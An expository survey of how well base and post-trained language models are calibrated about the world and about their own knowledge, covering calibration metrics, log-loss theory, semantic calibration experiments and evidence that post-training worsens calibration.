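# Calibration of base and post-trained language models about the world and about their own knowledge

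## Two questions a confidence figure can answer

A language model takes text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. Researchers can read the model's confidence from those probabilities or prompt it to write a percentage, then check the figures against the facts. A model is calibrated if about 70% of the claims it gives 70% confidence are true, and likewise at every other level. People can take a calibrated model's figures at face value, which helps when nobody has time to look up every answer.

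We can ask a model how likely it is that Idaho is the correct answer to the trivia question "What state's rodeo hall of fame was established in 2013?" We can also give the model only the question and ask how likely it is to answer correctly. Both requests return a number between 0 and 1, and we would ordinarily call either number the model's confidence. Whether Idaho is correct doesn't depend on the model, but whether the model will answer correctly depends on the text it was trained on and how much of that text it retained.

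Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, a study from the AI company Anthropic, call the first a question about the world and the second a question about the model. If a model has just answered "Idaho" and is asked to judge that answer, they class this as a question about the world, even though it looks like introspection, because the validity of the answer is "an external fact". They add in a footnote that their models had no way to tell tokens they had written from tokens that a third party had supplied.

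The two figures also have different targets. A judgement of "Idaho" has to match the truth about Idaho. For predictions about the model, Kadavath and colleagues drew 30 answers to each question at temperature 1, where the program picks each token in proportion to the model's own probabilities, and used the share of right answers as the target. The ideal prediction is two thirds for a model that gets 20 of the 30 right, and 10% for another model that gets 3 right on the same question. But the researcher Owain Evans pointed out to them that a model asked for a composite number between 1 and 100 could appear to know something by picking at random, since it would be right about three times in four.

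*CALIBER* (Finlay, Kurien and colleagues, 2026) formalizes a closely related contrast for models that reason at length before they answer. Let x be the question, z the reasoning and ŷ the answer, and let c equal 1 if the answer is correct. Confidence before answering estimates P(c = 1 | x), and confidence after answering estimates P(c = 1 | x, z, ŷ). The first quantity is the average of the second over all the responses the model might give. For example, if a model correctly answers Idaho in six attempts out of ten and names a wrong state in the other four, the right figure before answering is 60%. After each answer, a perfect judge would give 100% to Idaho and 0% to any other state.

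### Base models and post-training

A base model has only been through pretraining. Marks, Lindsey and Olah explain in *The Persona Selection Model* (2026) that in pretraining, the network is given the opening of a document, such as a book, news article, piece of code or forum thread, and learns to predict what follows. It therefore learns to predict text by many different authors and characters. It will answer a question if the preceding text makes an answer likely, so researchers often put a few solved examples before the question, which they call few-shot prompting. The word "you" also has no fixed referent for a base model. If a text contains the question "will you get this right?", the likely continuation is whatever the person in that text would write, and that person's knowledge may differ from the network's.

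The term "base model" has become a little looser with time. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a family of models whose developers released every stage of the training. The base models saw up to 5.9 trillion tokens in pretraining and then 100 billion more in a stage called midtraining, where the developers mixed in instructions and written-out reasoning. These base models still learn only by predicting the next token, but they have already read a fair amount of text that resembles an assistant's.

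Post-training turns a base model into an assistant. *OLMo-Detect* (2026) defines three common steps. Supervised fine-tuning continues next-token training on prompts paired with good responses. Direct preference optimization uses pairs of responses, one chosen and one rejected. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards lets the model attempt tasks and rewards it when its result passes a fixed check, such as a check that the final number is correct. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the reward comes instead from a second model trained to predict which responses people prefer. According to Marks and colleagues, all this training refines one character, the Assistant, out of the many whose text the base model can continue, so "you" now has something like a referent.

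Post-training usually takes less time than the training before it. For the 32-billion-parameter reasoning version of Olmo 3, it took about 9 days, compared with about 47 for everything before. Some developers publish a checkpoint, a saved copy of the network, after each stage, so researchers can compare a base model with the post-trained models built from it rather than with another company's assistant. *Represented but misread* (2026) does this for OLMo 2 7B and several other models.

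### Calibration and discrimination

Confidence figures can be poorly calibrated, as when claims held at 90% confidence are true only 80% of the time. They can also discriminate poorly, which means they fail to separate right answers from wrong ones. The usual scores all require a confidence for each example and a judgment of whether the answer is correct, as Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense note in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026). Ten invented predictions are enough to show how these scores work.

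| Predictions | Confidence | Outcome | Squared gap, each | Squared gaps, total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 4 | 0.9 | right (1) | 0.01 | 0.04 |
| 5 | 0.9 | wrong (0) | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| 6 | 0.1 | right (1) | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| 7 to 10 | 0.1 | wrong (0) | 0.01 | 0.04 |

Expected calibration error (ECE) sorts predictions into bins of similar confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its size. The five predictions at 0.9 have an accuracy of 0.8, and the five at 0.1 have an accuracy of 0.2. Both gaps are 0.1, so the ECE is 0.1, where 0 would be perfect. The ECE also depends on the choice of bins. If all ten predictions were in a single bin, average confidence and accuracy would both be 0.5 and the ECE would be 0. Kadavath and colleagues used ten bins with equal numbers of predictions, while ffrench-Constant, Huang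 and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, used ten bins of equal width.

The Brier score, which needs no bins, is the mean squared difference between probability and outcome. Here it is 1.70 divided by 10, or 0.17, and lower is better. It is a proper scoring rule, which means that a forecaster gets the best expected score only by reporting its true belief.

AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures only discrimination. It is the chance that a random right answer has higher confidence than a random wrong one, with ties counting half. For example, five right and five wrong answers make 25 right-wrong pairs. If the right answer has higher confidence in 16 pairs, lower in 1, and equal in 8, the AUROC is (16 + 8/2)/25 = 0.8. Guessing would give 0.5, and perfect discrimination would give 1.

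If we relabel the predictions, writing 0.8 wherever the table has 0.9 and 0.2 wherever it has 0.1, the ECE drops to 0 and the Brier score improves to 0.16. The AUROC stays at 0.8, because relabelling keeps the predictions in the same order and adds no information about which of the ten answers are correct. Given a sample of past outcomes, this kind of miscalibration is easy to correct without changing the model, but no relabelling that keeps the order can improve discrimination.

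The Brier score combines the two properties, and a decomposition that Allan Murphy published in 1973 separates them. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) describes its three terms: a reliability term that is zero under perfect calibration, a resolution term that is larger when forecasts separate easy cases from hard ones, and a base-rate term that no forecaster can change. The score is reliability minus resolution plus the base-rate term. For the table, that is 0.01 − 0.09 + 0.25 = 0.17.

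A forecaster can be perfectly calibrated without reading the questions. Suppose every item on a test has four options, exactly one of them right, and the forecaster always gives each option 25%. If each option is scored separately, all the predictions fall in one bin with an average confidence of 0.25, and exactly a quarter of the options are correct, so the ECE is 0. The AUROC is 0.5 because every right option ties with every wrong one. In each item, the right option contributes a squared gap of 0.5625 and each of the three wrong ones contributes 0.0625. These add up to 0.75, and dividing by the four options gives a Brier score of 0.1875.

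The trick works with any number of options, because any constant forecast equal to the overall accuracy has a calibration error of exactly zero, as Matta, Naphade and Zou (2026) prove in *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models*. They also observe that this calibration depends on the test as well as the forecaster, and may fail badly on part of the test, such as one topic or the hard items. Scoring conventions can also change the measured error. Kadavath and colleagues include every option in their calibration charts but only the likeliest one in their ECE, which they say gives a larger error. The convention makes little difference for the constant forecaster. If it must pick one of four options and does so at random, it is right a quarter of the time and its expected Brier score is again 0.1875, the baseline that ffrench-Constant and colleagues use.

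A low calibration error alone is therefore not evidence of knowledge. Comparing Brier scores from different tests can also mislead. The invented forecaster in the table scored 0.17 and the ignorant one 0.1875, even though the first separates right from wrong fairly well and the second not at all. The scores are close mostly because the tests have different base-rate terms, 0.25 where half the outcomes are right and 0.1875 where a quarter are.

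Confidence can also separate right answers from wrong ones perfectly (perfect discrimination) while being very poorly calibrated. *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI* (2026) describes someone who is 99% confident in every wrong answer and even more confident in every right one. Some authors, including Moran and Whiting (2026) in *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition*, use "calibration" for what most others call discrimination.

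### Four ways to get a figure

Researchers can measure the answer probability without asking the model about its confidence. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each conditional on the tokens before it. In a multiple-choice test, researchers label the options with letters and read off the probability of each letter in the place where the answer should come. They score these probabilities against the answer key, so the question is about the world, namely which option is right.

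Confidence is harder to measure for free-form answers because the same answer can be worded in different ways. Kadavath and colleagues give the example of "Washington" and "George Washington, the first US president", which split the probability of one answer between them. A common workaround is to sample many answers and measure the share that agree in meaning, which gives output consistency. Treating that share as confidence assumes, as Matta and colleagues state, that the spread of the model's answers matches its uncertainty about the truth.

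Answer probability is also relevant to the question about the model, which concerns its expected success rate. At temperature 1, that rate equals the total probability the model puts on right answers. Anyone with the output distribution and the answer key can calculate it, but that doesn't mean the model can report it before answering, without the key.

The prompt for P(True) gives a question and a proposed answer and asks whether the answer is (A) true or (B) false. The confidence figure is the probability of the "true" option, usually divided by the combined probability of both options. *Teaching Models to Express Their Uncertainty in Words* (2022) introduced a similar measure called "indirect logit", using arithmetic problems such as 952 − 55 with the proposed answer 897. P(True) is a measure of confidence about the world, because it makes no difference who proposed the answer.

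P(IK), short for the probability that "I know", estimates how likely a model is to answer a given question correctly. Kadavath and colleagues considered two ways to get it. One was to ask the model, "With what confidence could you answer this question?", and have it reply with a percentage. The other, which they chose, was to add a small extra output to the network, called a value head. They trained it on the model's own results, so a question the model answered correctly in 20 of 30 attempts appeared in the training data 20 times with the label "I know" and 10 times with the label "I don't know". The head had to be trained before it was useful, and the training also changed the rest of the network. This kind of P(IK) score therefore shows what a model can learn to predict about itself, which may be more than it could have predicted before the training.

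Stated confidence, which a model writes in words or as a percentage, can answer either question, depending only on how and when the model is asked. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) shows a model its earlier answer and asks how likely that answer is to be correct, with ten classes to choose from, ranging from "No chance" to "Almost certain". This is a question about the world. ffrench-Constant and colleagues ask for a letter and a probability in the same reply, so their figure also concerns a particular answer. *Beyond Calibration* (2026) asks the same model both questions about each item, one before it solves the problem and the other after it has seen its solution. Finlay and colleagues likewise have the model write one figure before its reasoning and another after its answer.

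A written percentage is also generated text, and it can be wrong in its own ways. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense point out that it conflates whether a model is internally uncertain with whether it puts that uncertainty into words accurately. *Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Humans and Large Language Models* (2025) separates explicit confidence, which a model writes out, from implicit confidence, which an observer infers from the model's probabilities. It compares implicit confidence to the behaviour of rats that wait longer for a food reward when they are surer of a choice. By this distinction, P(True) is implicit, even though the prompt asks for a verdict in plain English.

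### The claim and its rival

One claim is that base models are calibrated about the world but only weakly calibrated about what they themselves know. Evidence for the first half tends to come from answer probabilities and P(True), and evidence for the second from P(IK) and stated confidence, so the method often changes along with the question. A poor result for self-knowledge may therefore reflect a poor way of asking. "Weakly calibrated" could also mean that the confidence figures are too high or too low, which relabelling them would fix, or that they barely separate what a model knows from what it doesn't, which is a much more serious fault.

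Good figures on the second question would also need careful interpretation, because a model may only be judging how hard a question is for anyone. Kadavath and colleagues raised this rival explanation, and Moran and Whiting have since pressed it. A person who had never used a language model could guess that more models will miss the rodeo question than will miss "Who was the first president of the United States?"

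## Why next-token training yields calibration about the world

Pretraining adjusts a language model based only on the probability it assigned to the token that came next. The penalty for a low probability, called the log loss or cross-entropy, pushes the model's probabilities towards calibration without requiring the model to state how confident it is.

### What log loss rewards

A model's loss on each token is −ln p, measured in nats, where p is the probability it gave to the token that came next. The loss is 0.105 nats when p is 0.9 and 2.303 nats when p is 0.1, so training penalizes confident mistakes heavily.

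Suppose a model meets many questions with two possible answers and always gives 70% probability to one of them, but that answer is right only 60% of the time. Its expected loss is 0.6 × 0.357 + 0.4 × 1.204, or about 0.696 nats per question. Giving that answer 60% instead would lower the loss to 0.6 × 0.511 + 0.4 × 0.916, or about 0.673, which is the lowest expected loss any probability can achieve here. The overconfident model does slightly worse than a model that gives each answer 50%, which has a loss of about 0.693.

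The 0.673 is the entropy of a 60/40 split, which no forecast can remove. The extra 0.023 is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the model's distribution is from the true one and is zero only when the two match. The loss on a whole corpus splits the same way, so minimizing it means matching the distribution of the text. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) concludes from this that a model learns well-calibrated confidence when its training data represent the task.

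No network matches the distribution of human writing exactly, though, and one that falls short might also be badly calibrated. Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues (2023), in *When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?*, call it a folklore belief that minimizing a proper loss always gives calibration. Their counterexample uses logistic regression, a simple classifier. Items of class 0 are spread evenly between −3 and 1 on a line, and an equal number of items of class 1 are spread evenly between −1 and 3. Where the classes overlap, an item is equally likely to belong to either. But logistic regression has to fit a smooth S-shaped curve, which climbs steadily through the overlap, so it gives an item just below 1 a probability of class 1 well above the true 50%. A constant forecast of 50% would be perfectly calibrated, but the curve has a lower log loss because it separates the outer items.

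Their positive result requires much less than a perfect match. A rule can replace a finished model's confidence figures with other figures, as when we wrote 0.8 for 0.9 in the ten invented predictions. The model is perfectly calibrated exactly when no such rule lowers its expected loss. If claims held at 70% are true 60% of the time, replacing 70% with 60% lowers the loss, but if every figure already matches its frequency, no replacement does. A model can meet this condition and still have a loss far above the lowest possible, like the forecaster who gives every option 25%.

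Błasiok and colleagues then argue, less formally, that large networks should come close to meeting this condition. A few extra layers are enough to do a simple relabelling, so a thoroughly trained network should already have made any gain of this kind. Logistic regression can't do such a relabelling because its curve has a fixed shape. The gain also has to hold on new data. Older image classifiers were trained repeatedly on small datasets until they fitted them almost perfectly, and by then their training loss was a poor guide to their loss on new images. Many large language models are trained on each piece of text about once, which keeps their training loss close to their loss on new text.

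*Loss Minimization Yields Multicalibration for Large Neural Networks* (Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues, 2023) proves part of this argument. It shows that, except at a limited number of sizes, a network whose loss is nearly the lowest possible for its size is nearly calibrated, even within any large group of cases that a much smaller network could pick out. If such a network were miscalibrated, a slightly larger one could achieve a noticeably lower loss. Since the squared loss lies between 0 and 1, this can happen at only a limited number of sizes. The theorem concerns what networks of each size can represent, so it doesn't show that stochastic gradient descent, the usual training procedure, finds a network with nearly the lowest loss.

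Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, apply similar reasoning directly to generated text. They take all the texts whose probability under the model exceeds some threshold, and compare how often the model produces such texts with how often they occur in the training distribution. They show that the gap between these frequencies equals the rate at which the loss changes as all those probabilities are scaled up or down together. If there is a gap, some rescaling would lower the loss, so training has not yet minimized it. They point out that a small gap at one threshold is a weaker property than a low ECE.

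A model can predict single tokens well and still be poorly calibrated over long outputs. *Entropy-Aligned Decoding of LMs for Better Writing and Reasoning* (2026) restates a worst-case result in which small errors per token add up over a long generation, until the model's uncertainty about its own text no longer matches its uncertainty about human text. The theory doesn't yet settle what happens for outputs of intermediate length, such as a one-sentence answer to a trivia question.

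### From tokens to meanings

In the Apple study *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) ask whether a base model is calibrated about the meaning of its answers. They define a collapsing function, B, that maps every possible answer string to a class. For a question about the capital of France, "Paris" and "It's Paris" both belong to the Paris class. Semantic confidence is the total probability the model gives to answers in the most likely class. A model is semantically calibrated if, among questions where this confidence is 70%, the most likely class is right 70% of the time.

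To estimate semantic confidence, they draw 50 answers per question at temperature 1. If 35 of the 50 mean Paris, the semantic confidence is 70%. For short or step-by-step answers to maths problems, a program extracts the final answer and compares strings. For full-sentence answers, a second language model (Qwen3-14B-Instruct) first extracts a short answer, and on trivia questions it also judges which answers agree. Semantic confidence is a form of output consistency, and there is no obvious reason why next-token training should make it match accuracy.

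Nakkiran and colleagues start with the kind of relabelling that Błasiok and colleagues studied and apply it to strings. Suppose a model is 70% confident on a set of questions where it is right 60% of the time. We could lower its confidence to 60% by multiplying the probability of every string in the top class by 0.643 and then rescaling everything to sum to 1. The multiplication takes the top class from 0.7 to 0.45, and rescaling brings it to 0.45/(0.45 + 0.3) = 0.6. More generally, the multiplier is e raised to the power τ(c), where c is the semantic confidence and τ is any function with values between −1 and 1. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a model is perfectly semantically calibrated if and only if no change of this form lowers its expected loss. They also prove an approximate version, in which a model is nearly calibrated if and only if such changes can lower its expected loss only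 slightly.

The next step is to assume that pretraining leaves a base model with no improvement that would have been easy for it to learn. The theorem about networks of different sizes supports this only by analogy, because it is about the best network of each size rather than the one that training produces.

We still need to know when the change is easy to learn. A language model can't adjust the probability of a whole sentence directly, because it writes one token at a time. Suppose the answer might begin with "Paris", "Rome" or "The". The first two settle the answer, while "The" leaves a 70% chance that it will be Paris. To lower the overall probability of a Paris answer from 70% to 60%, the model has to cut the probability of "Paris" as the first token by a seventh, raise that of "Rome" by a third, and leave that of "The" unchanged, making the remaining adjustment later in the sentence.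 To do this, the network needs an estimate, at every token, of how likely the text so far is to lead to a Paris answer.

Nakkiran and colleagues prove that, given those estimates, a small circuit on top of the original model can compute the adjusted probabilities. The change is therefore easy to represent, and they conjecture that this makes it easy to learn. The hardest estimate is probably the first, when the model has seen the question but written nothing. Their working rule is therefore that a base model should be semantically calibrated if it could easily learn to output the distribution of its own answers directly from the question. Because this condition doesn't require the answers to be correct, we could test it without an answer key and use it to forecast whether the model's confidence will match its accuracy.

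The mechanism also requires the questions to resemble the training data. Nakkiran and colleagues would not expect calibration on TruthfulQA, a test of common human misconceptions. If most people who write about a topic repeat the same myth, log loss rewards a model for giving the myth a high probability. Training directly produces calibration about what people write, which is calibration about the world only where people's written answers generally agree with the facts.

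### How the prediction fared

The researchers ran more than 650 evaluations on base and instruct (post-trained) models from the Qwen, Gemma, Mistral and Llama families, with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. They used two sets of maths problems, GSM8K (grade-school word problems) and OpenMathInstruct-2 (mostly competition-level problems), and two sets of factual questions, TriviaQA and the much harder SimpleQA. Each prompt contained five solved examples in one of three styles: a word or phrase, a full sentence, or step-by-step reasoning followed by an answer (chain of thought, used only for maths). They measured calibration with a smoothed version of ECE.

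| Version and answer style | Does the theory predict calibration? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Base, short answer or sentence | Yes | Nearly all well calibrated |
| Base, step-by-step reasoning | No | Underconfident on both maths sets |
| Instruct, short answer or sentence | No | Many miscalibrated, typically overconfident |
| Instruct, step-by-step reasoning | No | Underconfident on GSM8K, overconfident on OpenMathInstruct-2 |

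Only the top row tests the mechanism, because "no" in the other rows means only that the mechanism gives no reason to expect calibration. In the top row, the models were well calibrated whether they answered in a word or in a sentence, even though the researchers had varied the sentence structure in the solved examples. Size also made little difference. Base models with under a billion parameters were well calibrated too, and accuracy did not correlate with calibration error across base models. Earlier studies had found that calibration on multiple-choice questions improves with size, so that trend may be specific to the multiple-choice format. A small model can be calibrated about trivia if its answers vary widely on the questions it gets wrong.

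Reasoning step by step usually makes answers to maths problems more accurate, but it made the base models' confidence too low. If we sample many solutions to one GSM8K problem, the most common final answer is almost always right, but often only a modest majority of the solutions reach it. For example, if 30 of 50 solutions reach the right answer and the rest scatter, the semantic confidence is 60%, well below the accuracy of the most common answer. The same base models were calibrated on the same kinds of problem when they had to answer immediately, so the difficulty of maths can't be the whole cause. In the conference version of the paper, Nakkiran and colleagues attribute the low confidence to the model's inability to predict its final answer before it has finished generating. To be calibrated, the model would need to estimate at the first token which answer a long solution will reach,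 but writing out the solution is useful because the model can't make that estimate without it.

To find which stage of post-training harms calibration, the researchers compared three models from one lineage: the base model Mistral-7B, a version after supervised fine-tuning, and that version after further training by direct preference optimization (DPO). The DPO model was badly miscalibrated. The fine-tuned model's calibration stayed closer to the base model's, as the theory would suggest, since supervised fine-tuning also minimizes log loss on text. Three models are a small sample, and the next section discusses other causes of miscalibration after post-training.

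They also tested the working rule. They added a LoRA adapter, a small set of trainable weights, to each of five Qwen2.5 base models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, and left the original weights unchanged. For each GSM8K question, they sampled 50 answers from the original model, reduced each to its final answer, and trained the adapter to produce those final answers directly from the question. For step-by-step answers, the adapter had to predict where the reasoning would end without writing it out. They then measured the KL divergence between the adapter's answer distribution and the original model's.

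Five models and three answer styles gave 15 points. Where the adapter learned the distribution well, the original model was also well calibrated. The points with both a large gap and a large calibration error were the step-by-step runs and the smallest model answering in sentences. So the correlation comes largely from the contrast between reasoning first and answering immediately, and it was measured on one dataset and one family of models. It would be more convincing if the gap also predicted differences in calibration among models that all answer immediately.

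### Whose knowledge "I know" reports

The same pressure applies to replies to "do you know this?" But log loss rewards a base model for predicting what the writer will say, so "I know" reflects what the writer knows. The text doesn't contain the model's own success rate, and the loss doesn't compare "I know" with that rate. This is mostly an inference from how pretraining works, although several studies argue for parts of it.

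Kalai and colleagues make the inference more exact with a formal model of arbitrary facts, such as birthdays. In the model, the training text gives the right answer with some fixed probability and otherwise contains "I don't know". Suppose the text gives a certain person's birthday 90% of the time. A network that has memorized the date minimizes its loss by assigning 90% probability to that date and 10% to "I don't know". A network that was never trained on the date minimizes its loss by also assigning 10% to "I don't know" and spreading the other 90% evenly over 365 dates, about 0.25% each. Both networks are calibrated, and both answer "I don't know" exactly as often as the training text does, even though only the first has memorized the date.

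When the second network writes a date, it will almost always be wrong. Kalai and colleagues derive such error rates from their model. If 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in the training data, they expect a base model to get at least 20% of birthday facts wrong. A model can hardly have a low calibration error on facts of this kind without making many false statements.

People also use the language of certainty for purposes other than reporting how often they are right. In *Navigating the Grey Area*, Zhou, Jurafsky and Hashimoto (2023) counted such phrases in the Stack Exchange portion of the Pile, a large public collection of pretraining text, and people asking for help sounded more certain than people providing it. "I'm sure" and "It must be" appeared 280 times per million words in questions and 104 times in answers, while "It could be" and "Maybe it's" appeared 222 times in questions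 and 436 times in answers. The researchers then read 100 uses of "I'm sure" in questions and "I think" in answers. They found remarks such as "I'm sure it's a simple error", where the asker is admitting ignorance, and many uses of "I think" that only made an instruction more polite.

Percentages in text are also a poor guide to certainty. In a sample of 100 uses of "100%" outside computer code, 22 expressed uncertainty, as in "I'm not 100% sure", and only 3 expressed complete certainty. When Zhou and colleagues put phrases in front of the answer to trivia questions, GPT-3 was right 42% of the time after "I'm certain it's", 56% after "I would need to double check but maybe it's", and 57% after "I'm 90% sure it's". The researchers supplied these phrases, so the experiment doesn't measure the model's own stated confidence, but it shows that the number in the phrase was a poor guide to whether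 the answer was right.

Chen, Lian and colleagues (2026) argue in *Internal Knowledge Without External Expression* that next-token training alone doesn't teach a model to admit ignorance. They trained a small model, with 318 million parameters, only on Classical Chinese. They then tested it on 92 real historical events, 92 invented ones, and 92 in which a real figure does something fictional, such as the poet Su Shi presenting the art of flying. Perplexity is e raised to the average log loss per token, so it is higher when the model gives the text a lower probability. It averaged 31.3 for real events, 74.7 for invented ones and 132.8 for the mixed ones, so the model distinguished true history from false to some degree. Yet it used phrases such as "does not know" in 8.3% of its replies to familiar questions and only 3.5% of its replies to unfamiliar ones.

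Their explanation is that ministers in the classical texts often begin with "this foolish minister does not know" and then give a detailed answer. The model reproduces this polite disclaimer when the format is familiar. Seven other small models, trained on English or Japanese, also did not express significantly more uncertainty on unfamiliar questions, and the Japanese ones hardly ever hedged.

This evidence fits the argument but is weaker than the paper's conclusions require. Chen and colleagues treat the reversed hedging as suggestive because it comes from seven checkpoints of a single training run. The largest model had only 1.56 billion parameters, and counting set phrases misses other ways of expressing doubt. Perplexity on an invented event measures how improbable a claim in the prompt is under the model, which is closer to a judgement about the world than to uncertainty about the model's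 own answer. The corpora also differ in language and subject as well as in writing conventions, so comparing them can't support their conclusion that conventions "entirely" determine how often a model hedges.

Pretraining text also always comes from outside the model. The forum post *instruction tuning and autoregressive distribution shift* points out that, when a training document mentions something unfamiliar, the best response is to treat it as news about the world and use it to predict the rest. When the model writes the document, an unfamiliar claim is one it has just made up, but it still trusts the text as it learned to do in training. The post adds that this is hard to correct later, because annotators can write good answers by knowing only what is true, but to write "I don't know" in the right places they need to know what the model knows.

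The argument has an exception, because recent corpora contain many documents about language models, including test scores and transcripts, from which a network could learn roughly how reliable such systems are. But those documents describe earlier models, so at best the network could use them to guess what a typical model knows.

### What a calibrated model could report

The answer probabilities nevertheless contain much of what a good reply would need. Suppose a model's possible answers to a question fall into three classes, with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and exactly one class is right. Suppose also that all three figures are calibrated, so that across many questions with this profile the three classes are right 60%, 30% and 10% of the time. If the model always gives its likeliest answer, it will be right 60% of the time. If it picks an answer at random according to its probabilities,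 it chooses the first class with probability 0.6, and that class is right with probability 0.6, and likewise for the others. Its chance of being right is then

0.6² + 0.3² + 0.1² = 0.36 + 0.09 + 0.01 = 0.46.

So the reply to "Will you answer this correctly?" should be "60%" or "46%", depending on how the program picks the answer. We can calculate both figures without an answer key.

The 46% is an average over questions. On any single question the right answer is fixed, so repeated sampling would succeed 60%, 30% or 10% of the time, depending on which answer is right. A P(IK) predictor trained on the share of right answers in 30 samples is trained to predict that rate. With only the answer probabilities, a predictor can't tell which rate applies, and the forecast with the lowest expected squared error is 0.46. To do better, it would need more information about which answer is right.

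The calculation also assumes more calibration than the theory predicts. Nakkiran and colleagues expect only the probability of the top class to be calibrated. They don't expect the whole distribution to be calibrated in general, because the set of possible corrections is too large to learn. If only the 0.6 is reliable, we don't know how the remaining 40% is split between the second and third answers. The success rate of a random sample could then be anywhere from 0.40, if the third answer is right whenever the first is wrong, to 0.48, if the second is.

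For base models that reason step by step, the calculation can badly underestimate accuracy. Suppose the shares are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, but the most common answer is nearly always right. The calculation gives an accuracy of 46% for a random sample and 60% for the most common answer, while the actual figures are about 60% and nearly 100%.

So when a base model answers immediately, anyone who can sample from it can get a fair estimate of how likely it is to be right. The theory also implies that, even before the first token, the network already has an estimate of what its answer will be. The network uses this estimate to set the probabilities of tokens in the answer, but pretraining never connects it to a phrase like "I'm 60% sure". The LoRA experiment shows that a little training can bring out the distribution of answers, at least on GSM8K, but it doesn't show whether a model can report anything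 similar when simply asked.

Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3, a deployed model, for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to reply only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all wrong. Anyone who saw the three replies together would conclude that the model didn't know, but no single reply gives any sign of this.

More systematic tests give mixed results. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) tests whether a model's answers to questions about language predict its own string probabilities better than a very similar model's probabilities do. According to the summary in *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), the answers did not. However, another team trained a model to predict its own behaviour, and it did so better than a second model could predict that behaviour.

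Some evidence also suggests that ordinary fine-tuning can produce a little self-prediction as a by-product. *Me, Myself, and π* (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on 500 prompts to begin its replies with randomly assigned words, then asked it, "What will my first word likely be?" The model tended to name the right word, though it had never seen that question in training. However, it was allowed only 50 possible replies, so it would have produced the same result if the prompt still made its trained word even slightly more likely. Predicting a word that training has just attached to a prompt is also much easier than estimating one's chance of being right, which depends on how probability is spread over many possible answers.

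## Answer probabilities before and after post-training

The best-known evidence that base models are calibrated comes from multiple-choice tests, where a model's confidence in an option is the probability it assigns to that option's letter. The assistant built from a base model is usually less well calibrated on the same test.

### Choosing among lettered options

Kadavath and colleagues tested base models of four sizes, from 800 million to 52 billion parameters. On BIG Bench, a large collection of varied tasks, the probabilities that the largest models assigned to answer options closely matched how often those options were right. Calibration improved with size in almost all cases, and also when five solved examples came before the question. Large models were also well calibrated on MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, and on TruthfulQA, the test of misconceptions where Nakkiran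 and colleagues would not expect calibration. The models may have been well calibrated on TruthfulQA because the true answer was among the options they saw.

Calibration was worse with BIG Bench's default formatting, in which one option can take several tokens. Kadavath and colleagues would not expect calibrated responses at all if the model couldn't see the options before choosing.

Calibration can also improve with size without models getting better at judging what they know. *On the Calibration of Large Language Models and Alignment* (Zhu, Xu and colleagues, 2023) tested Pythia, a family of eight base models with 70 million to 12 billion parameters, all trained on the same text in the same order. On MMLU, every model was barely more accurate than chance, yet the ECE fell steadily with size as the models became less confident. Zhu and colleagues suggest that the larger models may be more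 aware of what they can't do, but a model that is right about a quarter of the time can lower its ECE simply by moving its probability for every option towards 25%, whatever the question.

### When no option is right

In an ordinary multiple-choice question, one option is always correct, so a model only has to compare the options. If B seems four times as plausible as each of A, C and D, the model can give B four sevenths of the probability, or 57%, without judging how plausible B is on its own.

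Kadavath and colleagues replaced the last option with "none of the above", so the correct answer was no longer guaranteed to be listed. The new option was correct whenever the one it replaced had been. Accuracy on MMLU fell sharply, and calibration on that option became much worse. Even the 52-billion-parameter model was biased against choosing "none of the above", and neither five nor twenty solved examples fixed this.

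In the new version, B can be four times as plausible as A and C either because it is right or because it is the least bad of three wrong answers. The model has to tell these cases apart, which it can't do just by comparing the options. Most questions people ask a model are closer to this version, because the correct answer may not be among those the model can think of. Recognizing that all of its candidate answers are wrong is also close to recognizing that it doesn't know the answer. Good calibration on the standard format is therefore weaker evidence of self-knowledge than it seems.

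The failure could have a narrower cause, though. The models may have learned something misleading about the phrase "none of the above". The replacement also makes some questions ambiguous, although Kadavath and colleagues think it works for the vast majority of MMLU. The same models did much better when asked whether a single proposed answer was true, so they had some ability to judge an answer on its own.

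### GPT-4 before and after

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) plots calibration on a subset of MMLU for the pretrained and post-trained models. The report describes the pretrained model as highly calibrated and says that post-training "hurts calibration significantly". A loss of knowledge is an unlikely explanation, because the two models did equally well on average on the multiple-choice exam questions that OpenAI tried, and the post-trained model did much better on TruthfulQA.

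The plots cover one model and part of one test. OpenAI also gave almost no details of the post-training beyond saying that it used RLHF, so the plots can't show which stage made calibration worse. Most other developers have not published such plots. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense found no calibration results in the public reports for nine recent models or model families, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. The evidence about separate stages therefore comes from models with public weights, most with only 7 or 8 billion parameters.

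### Which stage does the damage?

Zhu and colleagues found that instruction tuning, which is supervised fine-tuning on instructions paired with responses, generally made calibration worse, while RLHF afterwards made little further difference. They started from the base model LLaMA-7B and measured calibration on three tasks: predicting a token in ordinary text, predicting the first token of a name in a Wikipedia passage, and answering MMLU questions.

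How much calibration worsened depended on the data and the training method. Zhu and colleagues compared equal amounts of two datasets. Alpaca, which consists of 52,000 pairs that a GPT model generated from 175 human-written examples, did more harm than OpenAssistant, which contains conversations written by volunteers. With OpenAssistant, calibration on MMLU was better than the base model's after one pass through the data but worsened on later passes. When the researchers trained only a LoRA adapter, calibration hardly worsened with further passes.

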